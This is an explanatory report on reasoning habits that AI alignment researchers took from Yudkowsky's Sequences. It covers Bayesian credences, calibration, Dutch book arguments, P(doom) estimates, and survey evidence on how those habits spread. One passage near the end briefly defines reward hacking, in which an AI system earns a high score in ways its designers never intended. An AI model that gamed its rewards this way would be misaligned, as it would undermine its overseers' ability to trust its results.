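# Habits of thought that alignment researchers took from the rationalist Sequences

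## What the Sequences are and what they taught

The Sequences are several hundred blog posts about how to reason well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, published them between 2006 and 2009. They cover probability, self-deception, the meanings of words, evolution, quantum physics and ethics. Many of the first AI alignment researchers read them. Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems, especially ones more capable than people, whose goals fit human values.

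A rationalist community of people and institutions also formed around the posts and the web forum LessWrong. Its members use "rationality" to mean forming the most accurate beliefs that the evidence allows and making the choices that best serve one's goals, which has little to do with suppressing emotion.

### Where the posts came from

Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up AI. In 1996, aged 17, he declared that he had had enough of dictatorships, disease and world hunger. According to UnHerd (2020), he wanted to create a superintelligent machine as quickly as possible and let it solve the world's problems. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to pursue that goal. Within about three years he had concluded that aligning such a machine with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute shifted most of its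 research to that problem. The institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. MIRI says it was the first organisation to treat the alignment of superintelligent AI as a technical problem. It now argues that AI development should stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

Few people joined Yudkowsky at first. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes an account in which he finds, over the years, that people struggle to think clearly about AI risk and often dismiss it. He has explained that he wrote the Sequences because, after trying for several years to interest others in the problem, he decided he would have to go back and teach the basics before anyone could follow the advanced arguments. He thought an appeal on behalf of sick kittens would beat an appeal on behalf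 of the human future unless the audience understood ideas such as scope insensitivity, the tendency of people's concern to stay nearly flat as the number of victims rises.

The posts were, among other things, a very long introduction to an argument about AI, and MIRI lists them under field-building in its own history. Yudkowsky had the argument's conclusion in mind when he chose what to teach. That does not make the lessons wrong, but it matters because some of the habits make that conclusion easier to reach.

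The posts first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Yudkowsky wrote roughly a post a day for two years. In early 2009, after the topics on Overcoming Bias had drifted, he moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, and used his old posts as its first content (Bloom, 2019, *A brief history of LessWrong*). Activity on LessWrong nearly stopped around 2015 and recovered two years later under a new team. That team, now called Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for alignment research. LessWrong still recommends that newcomers start with the Sequences.

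The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) came from the same concern about clear thinking. Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, began working on the problem in 2011. From 2012 to early 2020, CFAR taught reasoning techniques in about 60 residential workshops of four and a half days each. By its own count, it has 1,317 alumni. It resumed its workshops in late 2025 after a pause of about five years.

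### What is in them

The name comes from Yudkowsky's word for a series of posts on a common theme. He arranged about half of the posts into such sequences, as the Alignment Forum's *original sequences* page explains. In 2015 MIRI published an edited selection as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. In *Rationality*, LessWrong's entry on the book, Bensinger counts 333 essays in 26 sequences, grouped into six parts.

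The first part, "Map and Territory", covers belief and evidence. The second and longest, "How to Actually Change Your Mind", covers how people protect beliefs they ought to drop. The next three parts cover evolution and how language works, physics and the nature of mind, and ethics. The last part, "Becoming Stronger", opens with Yudkowsky's account of his worst philosophical mistakes and ends with advice on building groups of people who want to think better.

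The posts are more personal than a textbook, often rude, and full of parables and invented dialogues. Yudkowsky likes to reason out loud, one step at a time. Sheon Han, a writer who discovered the posts in 2015 and later became less enthusiastic about them, describes this method fairly in *Rat Traps*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. Han compares the effect at its best to dominoes falling into place, but adds that at its worst the method leads Yudkowsky to reinvent the wheel. A reader who works through several hundred of these posts gets a lot of exposure to long chains of argument, whatever the posts are about.

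In the preface to *Rationality*, written in February 2015, Yudkowsky says his largest mistake was failing to see that the hard part of learning to think well is practice rather than theory. His second was choosing grand, abstract problems as examples instead of everyday ones that readers could have practised on. He also thinks he wrote too much about belief and too little about action, and that his open scorn for ideas he found stupid risked building a community that routinely mocks low-status outsiders. The first two mistakes affected what readers could have learned. Readers watched him apply a style of reasoning to consciousness, quantum mechanics and the future of intelligence, where feedback is slow or absent, and the posts gave them few exercises that could show them they were doing it badly.

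### The psychology of bias

Yudkowsky drew on two bodies of theory. One is the experimental study of cognitive bias, which goes back to a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Biases*, his introduction to the book, Bensinger explains bias with an urn of seventy white balls and thirty red ones. Someone who draws ten balls and guesses the urn's contents from them will often be a little off, but the errors go in both directions and shrink as the sample grows. If the white balls are heavier and sink to the bottom, samples from the top will consistently have too many red balls, and drawing more may not help. A cognitive bias is also a consistent error, but it comes from the person drawing the conclusion rather than from the sample.

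One of his examples comes from Tversky and Kahneman, who found that people thought a strong tennis player less likely to lose the first set than to lose the first set and win the match. This cannot be right, since a player who loses the first set and wins the match has still lost the first set. People judged the comeback more likely because it makes a better story. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

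The other example is base rate neglect. When asked whether a shy man named Steve is more likely to be a librarian or a salesperson, most people say librarian, because shyness fits the stereotype. But salespeople outnumber librarians in the United States by about seventy-five to one. Even if every librarian were shy, Steve would more likely be a salesperson as long as more than one in seventy-five salespeople were shy.

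Not everyone accepts that such patterns are errors. Grawitch, in *Are Cognitive Biases Systematic Errors—or Adaptive Tools?*, calls Tversky and Kahneman's definition deeply flawed and argues that biases mislead people less than popular accounts suggest. Some of the psychology that was fashionable when Yudkowsky wrote has since failed to replicate. The two examples above are harder to dispute because arithmetic shows the error in each.

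### Bayes's theorem

To call a judgement biased, one needs a standard of what an unbiased judgement would be. For Yudkowsky that standard is Bayesian probability, the other body of theory. On the frequentist view of probability, a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions, so a one-off event such as a nuclear war this century does not have one. On the Bayesian view a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, and any claim can have one. The usual word for such a degree of belief is a credence. Bayes's theorem gives the rule for revising a credence when new evidence arrives:

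P(A|X) = P(X|A) × P(A) / [P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)]

Here A is the claim and X is the evidence. P(A), the prior, is the credence in A before seeing the evidence, and P(A|X), the posterior, is the credence afterwards. P(X|A) is the chance of seeing this evidence if A is true, and P(X|¬A) is the chance of seeing it if A is false.

Yudkowsky's primer, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, on the site Read the Sequences, works through a medical example. One per cent of women aged forty who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who do not. The problem is to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

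Among 10,000 such women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, about 950 also test positive. Only 80 of the roughly 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, so the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 80/1,030, or 7.8%. The theorem gives the same figure: 0.80 × 0.01 divided by (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99).

Most doctors who try this problem answer between 70% and 80%, and only around 15% get it right. Like people who take Steve for a librarian, they look at how well the evidence fits the claim and forget how rare the condition was to begin with. When researchers restated the problem as counts of women instead of percentages, nearly half of the doctors solved it.

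The calculation can be repeated as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky imagines a second, independent test that is positive for 90% of women with cancer and 5% of those without. If the woman also tests positive on this one, 7.8% becomes the new prior and her probability of cancer rises to about 60%. The theorem also explains his dislike of certainty. If the prior is exactly 1, the posterior is also 1 whatever the evidence, so a person who is literally certain cannot learn from evidence. Even near-certainty is demanding. According to a LessWrong summary of the 2008 posts, being 99.9999% confident means expecting only one error in a million equally confident statements.

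Yudkowsky compared Bayes's theorem to the laws of thermodynamics. Those laws limit how much work any engine can extract from a difference in temperature, and he held that the theorem similarly limits how much anyone can learn from a given piece of evidence. On this view, the scientific method is a special case of the theorem, and there is a single correct amount by which a piece of evidence should change a given person's beliefs.

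The mammogram problem is an easy case, though, because all three inputs are frequencies that a hospital can count. The primer says that priors can be checked against reality, for instance by surveying how many women have the disease. There is no population to survey for a question such as whether a superintelligent machine would turn on its makers. The theorem still constrains how a person's credences should fit together, but it does not supply the inputs.

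### The habits and the restraints

In this report, a habit of thought is what a person does first when handling a question, usually without deciding to. It differs from a doctrine, which is a claim that a person holds to be true. A reader could reject the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky defended at length, and still pick up his way of arguing. A habit also differs from a vocabulary. Han notes that words such as "updating" and "Bayesian" have spread from the rationalists to Silicon Valley at large, but shared jargon is weak evidence of a shared habit, because plenty of people say they have "updated" without having a number in mind.

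Six habits are at issue:

- Stating beliefs as numerical credences, where other people would say "probably" or "I doubt it".
- Choosing by expected value (the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up), even when moral feeling objects.
- Dissolving philosophical questions by asking what in the mind makes them seem puzzling, and expecting little help from academic philosophers.
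- Distrusting expert consensus when one's own reading of the arguments points elsewhere.
- Forecasting from a causal model of the case in hand (the inside view), in preference to the record of similar cases (the outside view).
- Trusting a long argument, and accepting its conclusion because each step looked sound.

Some of these are explicit lessons in posts such as "Infinite Certainty" and "Dissolving the Question". The last two are harder to match to a particular post, and readers were more likely to learn them by seeing how Yudkowsky worked through problems.

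Yudkowsky also taught restraints at length, and one follows from Bayes' theorem. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 20 of those with cancer test negative, along with about 8,950 of the healthy ones, so a woman with a negative result has a 0.2% chance of cancer. Her credence starts at 1%, then rises to 7.8% after a positive result or falls to 0.2% after a negative one. The average of those two, weighted by how often each result occurs, is exactly the original 1%. Yudkowsky called this conservation of expected evidence. If a result would strengthen a theory, its absence has to weaken the theory, and anyone who counts both outcomes as support has made an error. The practical advice is to look for tests that one's favourite theory could fail.

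"The Bottom Line" applies the same thought to arguing. Suppose one of two boxes holds a diamond, and a salesman writes "the diamond is in box A" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with reasons. Those reasons don't affect where the diamond is. Whether his bottom line is accurate depends only on how he chose it. Another post, "The Importance of Saying 'Oops'", urges people to admit a mistake outright and drop the belief.

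Several posts argue against the habits on the list. "Buy Now Or Forever Hold Your Peace" tells readers who think they reason better than a prediction market to bet and take the profit, and to consider what it implies about that belief if they don't. "Planning Fallacy", one of the book's first ten posts, recommends the outside view for estimating how long a project will take. "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" argues for limits on when people should act on a calculation of consequences.

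The book's introduction gives reason to doubt that readers took in the restraints along with the habits. In it, Bensinger warns that learning about biases can make people more overconfident, because it becomes easy to spot biases in everyone else. He describes an experiment in which people correctly predicted that knowing a painting was by a famous artist would colour their opinion of it, but afterwards said they had judged the paintings objectively.

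## How the habits reached alignment researchers

There is good evidence that many alignment researchers read the Sequences or learned from people who had. Showing that the reading changed how anyone thinks is much harder, because people who finish several hundred blog posts about probability and bias were probably already interested in those subjects.

### The channels

Many readers first encountered these ideas in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a very long fan fiction novel that Yudkowsky published from 2010 to 2015. In it, Harry grows up with a scientist for an adoptive father and runs experiments on magic. The novel covers many of the same lessons as the posts. In LessWrong's 2024 community survey, 57 of 260 respondents (22%) had found the site through HPMOR, more than through any other source. Scott Alexander's blogs, *Slate Star Codex* and *Astral Codex Ten*,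 came next with 17%. Of the 42 respondents who had arrived within the past year, eight still came from HPMOR, a decade after its last chapter.

CFAR's workshops reached fewer people, and only 18 of 269 respondents to the same survey had attended a full one. But CFAR and MIRI also ran joint programmes for potential alignment researchers, including AI Risk for Computer Scientists and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. Researchers who attended one could learn the habits from the instructors without reading any posts. In 2020, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked people what had most helped them to do good. When credit for an answer was split between two organisations, the respondent had usually named one of these programmes. In the LessWrong survey, 34 of 268 respondents had also found a job or hired someone through the community.

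LessWrong's software also gives writers a reason to pick up the local style. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. The Dovetail fellowship trains people in agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what agents, goals and decisions are. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, one of its organisers invited the fellows to introduce themselves so that they could earn the karma they needed to start posting their research. Since 2019 Lightcone Infrastructure has also run an annual review to pick out the best writing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Someone who wants a good reception there has to write for an audience that likes explicit credences and step-by-step argument. Some of the site's vocabulary has spread beyond it. According to Lightcone, the term "P(doom)", meaning a person's credence that advanced AI will cause human extinction or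 a comparable catastrophe, began in LessWrong comments. An interviewer later asked Lina Khan for her P(doom) when she was head of the US Federal Trade Commission.

The fullest study of these channels is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They looked at four places where the community's ideas develop and spread: online community-building (forums and career advice), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and methods of producing knowledge. To show how people enter it, they imagine a computer science student who joins a student group, reads books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, moves on to the forums, and ends up building language models at a tech company while reading safety papers in the evenings.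 The Sequences aren't part of this example, so the student would pick up the rationalist style second-hand, on the forums.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about monoculture from the ethnography, because close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation make it easy for everyone to think alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. If that is right, newcomers had fewer teachers with competing views than students in an ordinary discipline. But an ethnography of one community has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of a member's reasoning came from the community and how much the member had before joining.

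### What the surveys measured

Of the 279 respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey, 270 answered the question about the Sequences. Of those 270, 41% had read all or nearly all of the posts, and 64% had read at least about half. Around 10% had never looked at them or never heard of them. On other questions, 15% said they worked or studied in AI, and 24% said they were members of the AI alignment community, while another 29% answered "sorta".

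These numbers can't be combined into a claim about alignment researchers, because the published totals don't show how much those researchers had read. The totals also come from a small, keen group. Participation had fallen from 3,083 in 2016, and 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the front page, which can't be typical of the site's readers. LessWrong opened another census in December 2025, but the site's *Surveys* page listed no results from it as of June 2026.

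Open Philanthropy surveyed a group closer to alignment researchers. Between September and November 2020 it collected answers from 217 people, mostly working on or interested in "longtermist" causes, which aim to benefit the long-run future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. It invited people whose careers it thought especially promising. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Yudkowsky's writings were among the influences that scored well on every measure, along with the works of Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI were in a second tier that did well on some measures and worse on others.

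That is evidence of influence, but on people's "expected positive impact on the world", not necessarily on how they think. Someone who read a few posts, became worried about AI and changed careers would rightly give Yudkowsky a high score, even if they reasoned the same way as before. Written works as a whole also scored lower than one might expect. Across the 34 items on the list, organisations got 60–70% of the credit and written works 20–30%. On a measure that also counted direct contact with particular people, such contact got about 30% and written works about 15%. When respondents could name anything, roughly half of the 867 factors they listed had no clear link to effective altruism or neighbouring communities, such as a supportive family or a naturally open mind.

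Rose also found that respondents were more often negative about rationalist organisations and writings than about the others. The sample includes only people who were doing longtermist work in 2020, so it leaves out anyone whom those writings drove away entirely.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on AE Studio's spring 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, which covered their demographics, personalities and opinions. The researchers greatly overestimated how much their community values high intelligence. They also overestimated how worried their colleagues were that alignment research might speed up AI capabilities. A newcomer trying to fit in may therefore be copying an exaggerated version of the community's views. However, the survey answers show only what researchers believe, not where they got those beliefs.

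### Taught, attracted or inherited

If the texts taught the habits, people should reason differently after reading them, and heavier readers should show more of whatever is peculiar to the texts. If the texts mostly attracted people who already thought this way, those people should have reasoned differently from others before reading them, and extra reading should make little difference among people with similar temperaments and training. If the habits came from older sources, people who found those sources another way should have them too, probably without the LessWrong vocabulary. The explanation could easily differ from habit to habit.

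Some small experiments in the LessWrong surveys are the closest thing to a test of teaching. The 2024 survey tested for the conjunction fallacy by splitting respondents according to whether their birth date was odd or even. One group gave separate probabilities for Donald Trump's tariffs and for spending cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and the other gave a probability for both together.

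| Average probability given | Tariffs | DOGE cuts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 36% | 23% | 26% |
| Read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 36% | 23% | 19% |
| In the community for more than five years | 33% | 17% | 22% |

Both events together can't be more likely than the cuts alone, so the respondents as a whole seem to have made the mistake, while the heavy readers seem to have avoided it. We would expect this if the Sequences had taught readers to avoid the fallacy, which they discuss by name. But each average for the heavy readers comes from fewer than 50 people, and the long-standing members, who should have learned the lesson too, did no better than everyone else.

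A check on forecasting found even less. The survey's organiser scored each person's answers to six prediction questions from the 2023 survey using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The 80 people who answered all six questions averaged 0.213, and the 35 of them who had read nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212. The person with the best score had read less than a quarter of the posts, and the person with the worst had read nearly all of them. Six questions are far too few to rank individuals, but the scores show no sign of a large benefit from reading the Sequences.

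Workshops did better on a narrower test, which was whether people felt comfortable using goal factoring. This CFAR technique involves working out which goals an activity serves and whether something else would serve them better. Of 19 respondents who had taken CFAR classes, 7 felt very comfortable using it, compared with 19 of the 169 who had not. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because few people would know the technique without CFAR. However, these answers measure self-reported comfort with a named exercise, not whether it became a habit that shapes how a person does research.

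Whole doctrines seem to transmit less reliably. The average respondent in 2024 gave Yudkowsky's favoured many-worlds interpretation a probability of 48.5%.

The case for selection is strong. Open Philanthropy reports that 68% of its survey respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with about 45% of Harvard undergraduates in 2015. About 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working on one. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 58% of respondents worked or studied in computing. People like this are likely to be comfortable with numerical probabilities whether or not they have heard of Yudkowsky. One of the Dovetail fellows wrote that they were already looking for material on rationality when they came across LessWrong in 2023, and that they found the Sequences "quite revealing". Their earlier interest in rationality fits selection, though the Sequences may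 also have taught them something.

Open Philanthropy also found that 13 of its 217 respondents had come across two parts of this world separately, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and only later learned that they were connected. The survey did not ask about this directly, so the true number is probably higher. A certain kind of person seems to have been drawn to several parts of this world independently.

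Critics of AI safety tend to trace it to older sources. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who connect the movement to a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism (the hope of using technology to go beyond human limits) and its offshoot Extropianism. They connect these ideologies to the eugenics tradition. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that increasingly capable machines could dominate people.

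These histories explain why researchers worry about AI better than they explain how researchers reason. Someone can get a fear of runaway machines from Wiener without learning any particular way of handling evidence. Bayes's theorem, expected value and the psychology of bias are all older than the Sequences, and Overcoming Bias was an economist's blog as much as Yudkowsky's. Machine-learning researchers often learn Bayes's theorem in their coursework, so putting a number on a belief is very weak evidence that a researcher has read Yudkowsky. Habits that are harder to pick up elsewhere, such as dissolving philosophical questions, are better evidence.

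A proper test would survey people before they start reading the posts or join a fellowship, survey them again a year later, and compare them with similar people who did neither. Neither the LessWrong surveys nor Open Philanthropy's did this. On the present evidence, selection explains much of who is in the community, and people probably learned vocabulary and a few named techniques from the texts and workshops. It is much less certain that they also learned the deeper habits, such as trusting a long argument, that way.

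### Early MIRI, effective altruism and machine learning

The early MIRI researchers were the most exposed to the Sequences. Some, such as Salamon, worked there while Yudkowsky was writing the posts. One early research associate recalled joining in the hope of working on the mathematics of decision theory. The link between the Sequences and a way of doing research is probably strongest in this group, but it is also the group in which the effects of teaching and selection are hardest to separate, since anyone who joined because of the posts had already found their arguments appealing.

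Researchers who came through effective altruism learned from more varied sources. The median respondent to the Open Philanthropy survey first met these ideas in 2015, at the age of 20, and 36% of first encounters involved a friend or other personal contact. Open Philanthropy reported that a somewhat larger share of its respondents had come through LessWrong or HPMOR than in a broader survey of effective altruists conducted the same year. Yudkowsky was one of several influences on this group, and some of the others encouraged similar habits. Someone who compares careers by how much good they would do could just as easily have learned that from Singer or 80,000 Hours as from the Sequences.

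People who come from machine learning can work on alignment without reading the Sequences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned broad worries about advanced AI into five technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers never intended. A researcher can work on that for years without an opinion about Bayesian probability or academic philosophy. The Sequences are likely to influence such researchers only through colleagues, forum discussions and other people's choice of problems, and existing surveys would mostly miss this. The year someone entered the field is also only a rough guide to whether the Sequences influenced them. For example, the Dovetail fellow who praised the Sequences joined the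 programme in November 2025, to work on agent foundations.

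## Stating beliefs as numerical probabilities

Someone with this habit assigns a probability to any uncertain claim and revises it as evidence comes in. They might give an experiment a 70% chance of working, then lower that to 40% after a failed pilot. They also assign probabilities to events that can happen only once. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander defends doing this for events such as a landing on Mars before 2050 or AI destroying humanity this century.

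### Probability as a state of mind

In *Probability is in the Mind* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a coin that you know is biased, though you don't know which way. Someone has flipped it and covered the result. Yudkowsky puts the probability of heads at 50%, since the coin has already landed and you have no more reason to expect heads than tails. A frequentist would disagree, because a biased coin doesn't come up heads half the time. A robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics might predict such flips with 90% accuracy. You and the robot would then give different probabilities for the same flip, and neither of you would be wrong.

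It is also reasonable to assign a probability to a one-off event such as a war, since people can be partly ignorant about it just as they can about a coin toss. However, the probability they assign may still be inaccurate.

The Sequences also taught that a belief should constrain what a person expects to see. "It may well rain" fits either a wet day or a dry one. Someone who gives a 90% chance of rain should be fairly surprised by a dry day, and anyone who records such forecasts can check whether about one in ten is followed by a dry day.

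Yudkowsky rewrites probabilities as odds in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* to explain why he rejects credences of 0 and 1. Odds also make updating easier. Suppose a bell rings 20% of the time when a die shows a one and 10% of the time when it shows anything else. The odds of a one start at 1:5. The bell is twice as likely to ring if the die shows a one, so hearing it doubles the odds to 2:5, which is a probability of 2/7, or about 29%.

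Raising a probability only slightly, from 99.99% to 99.999%, takes evidence about ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, because the odds rise from 9,999:1 to 99,999:1. A probability of 1 corresponds to infinite odds, which no finite amount of evidence could justify.

### The Dutch book argument

Yudkowsky warns that people who ignore the laws of probability will make "stupid bets". The standard version of this warning is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. In the simplest example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has 51% credence in both a claim and its negation. They would pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. One of the tickets must pay out, so they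 would spend $1.02 to get $1.

The conjunction fallacy costs money in the same way. Someone who held the LessWrong survey's average credences, 23% for spending cuts and 26% for cuts and tariffs together, would sell a ticket on the cuts for 23 cents and buy a ticket on both events for 26 cents, which leaves them down 3 cents. If both events happen, they collect $1 on the ticket they bought and pay $1 on the one they sold. If only the cuts happen, they lose another dollar.

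The general argument covers three rules: no probability is below 0, a logical truth has a probability of 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities.

1. If your credence in a claim is q, you should be willing to buy or sell, for q dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.
2. If your credences break the rules, some set of these bets will lose you money whatever happens.
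3. If your credences obey the rules, no such set exists.
4. Being open to a sure loss is a fault that you could have avoided, so your credences should obey the rules.

Steps 2 and 3 are theorems, and philosophers mostly attack the other two. People can refuse to bet, and may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. The philosopher Alan Hájek also points out that incoherent credences make a sure profit possible if someone offers the same bets the other way round. He calls this a "Czech Book". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that people should accept bets they consider favourable as well as those they consider exactly fair.

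Logical truths are a harder problem. A mathematician who has not seen a proof of a difficult theorem might reasonably be 50% confident in it. If the theorem is true, the rules of probability require 100% confidence, so the mathematician is open to bets that guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky's ban on certainty breaks the same rule, and he acknowledges that probability theorists would have to rederive some of their results without that rule.

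Ramsey thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the person with two 51% credences has made a mistake by putting two prices on the same thing, even if nobody ever offers the bets that would lose them money.

But the Dutch book argument is only about whether credences are consistent with each other, and it can't show that any of them are accurate. Someone who gives a 95% chance to rain in the middle of the Sahara tomorrow, and 5% to no rain, is coherent. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from them, though one who knows how rarely it rains there will probably make money.

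### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for their other forecasts. Judging this requires a track record, because a single forecast provides very little evidence of calibration. Suppose someone predicted a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria by the end of 2018. He didn't, so the Brier score for that forecast is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. If he had, it would have been (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Lower scores are better, but the forecaster might have made a good estimate and been unlucky.

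Over many forecasts, luck matters less. Take three people forecasting rain for 20 days, 14 of which turn out wet.

- Ann says 70% every day. She is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21.
- Ben says 90% on ten days, nine of them wet, and 50% on the other ten, five of them wet. He is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.17.
- Cat says 100% every day and scores 0.30.

Ben beats Ann because he can tell the wetter days from the others, which calibration alone doesn't measure. Cat would have got a better score, 0.25, by saying 50% every day.

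Numbers like Ben's are useful only if people can make such fine distinctions about things that matter. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category, as if the forecaster had used words instead of a number, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

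| Median increase in Brier score | Two categories (such as "we judge that") | Three categories (low, moderate or high confidence) | Seven equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| Untrained people working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% |

The fine detail in the forecasters' numbers was informative, especially for the best forecasters. For most people, though, nearly all the benefit came from having seven levels instead of two or three. When an untrained person says 62%, you learn little more than if they had said "likely", provided everyone agrees on what "likely" means.

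In practice, people disagree about what verbal estimates of probability mean. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took that as good odds. Writing "30%" would have prevented the misunderstanding, even if the estimate was rough.

This is good evidence for using numbers on questions like those in the tournament. The average forecast came 76 days before the question closed, and each question needed wording precise enough for judges to record an outcome. Friedman and colleagues say their data can't settle whether the findings extend to forecasts several years ahead. The results also give reason for caution about probabilities below about 14%, a range that includes many P(doom) figures. When the researchers rounded forecasts in that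 range into a single category, superforecasters' scores got much worse, but the median score for all forecasters improved slightly.

### P(doom)

A P(doom) lacks the features that made the tournament forecasts testable. The event is decades away, people disagree even on how to word the question, and if it happens, nobody will be around to score the forecasts.

Published estimates of existential risk from AI vary widely. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) cites a late-2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance and the median specialist forecaster gave it 0.38%. Lina Khan presented her P(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist. These figures are all at least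 two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so they are better evidence of how much people disagreed than of what anyone believes now.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives another estimate, about 1.6%, for the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control artificial general intelligence. Bates wrote the essay for a contest that worked with a range of 7% to 35%, and thinks a single figure is misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose you think the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. Your average is about 10%, a level of risk you don't think is likely. Someone confident that the risk is close to 10% would report the same number, despite having very different beliefs about the risk.

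Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. "Human extinction by 2100" is a narrower outcome than "catastrophe", and a figure for this century should be lower than one with no time limit. It also matters whether the forecaster assumes that people will try to prevent the disaster. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids as an example. If we were sure we could deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. One can estimate the asteroid risk as if nobody intervened, but that baseline is hard to define for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product. A low P(doom) could therefore mean that the forecaster thinks the problem is easy, or that they expect people to work very hard on it.

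In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, gives an example of what numbers add to an argument. Hickman imagines two people, one with a P(doom) of one in a million and the other with 10%. They agree that they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first thinks such an attack has a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise their P(doom) to one in a thousand. The second gives it an 80% chance and would go up only to 10.2%. By stating these figures, they find out that they disagree about the near future as well as the distant one, and that they may soon be able to see who was right.

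The first person's numbers are inconsistent, however. If there is a 1% chance of the attack, and a one in a thousand chance of doom after it, then the probability of doom by that route alone is one in 100,000, which is ten times the one in a million they started with. Hickman describes the change as tenfold, but going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold rise. A tenfold rise, to one in 100,000, would have been coherent. This slip in an illustration doesn't damage Hickman's case. If anything it helps, because a reader can catch the error with one multiplication, but couldn't have checked a statement like "I think it's extremely unlikely, but I'd be far more worried after an attack like that".

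A P(doom) is most useful as a summary of other beliefs, when the person giving it also states how they define doom, the time limit, and what would change the number. On its own, it mostly shows how worried that person is.

### Should extinction probabilities inform policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these numbers. They argue that nobody has a good reason for any particular estimate, and that a government owes people a reason when it restricts their freedom. They largely agree with Alexander that it is acceptable to give probabilities to unique events.

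Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers combine both methods for asteroids, since they have seen thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to extrapolate to large ones, but AI has no equivalent theory. The third is the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as feelings "dressed up as numbers". Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the usual reply to the claim that an event has no precedent, which is that every event is unique in some way and the answer depends on what one counts as similar. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they put extinction from AI at the extreme end.

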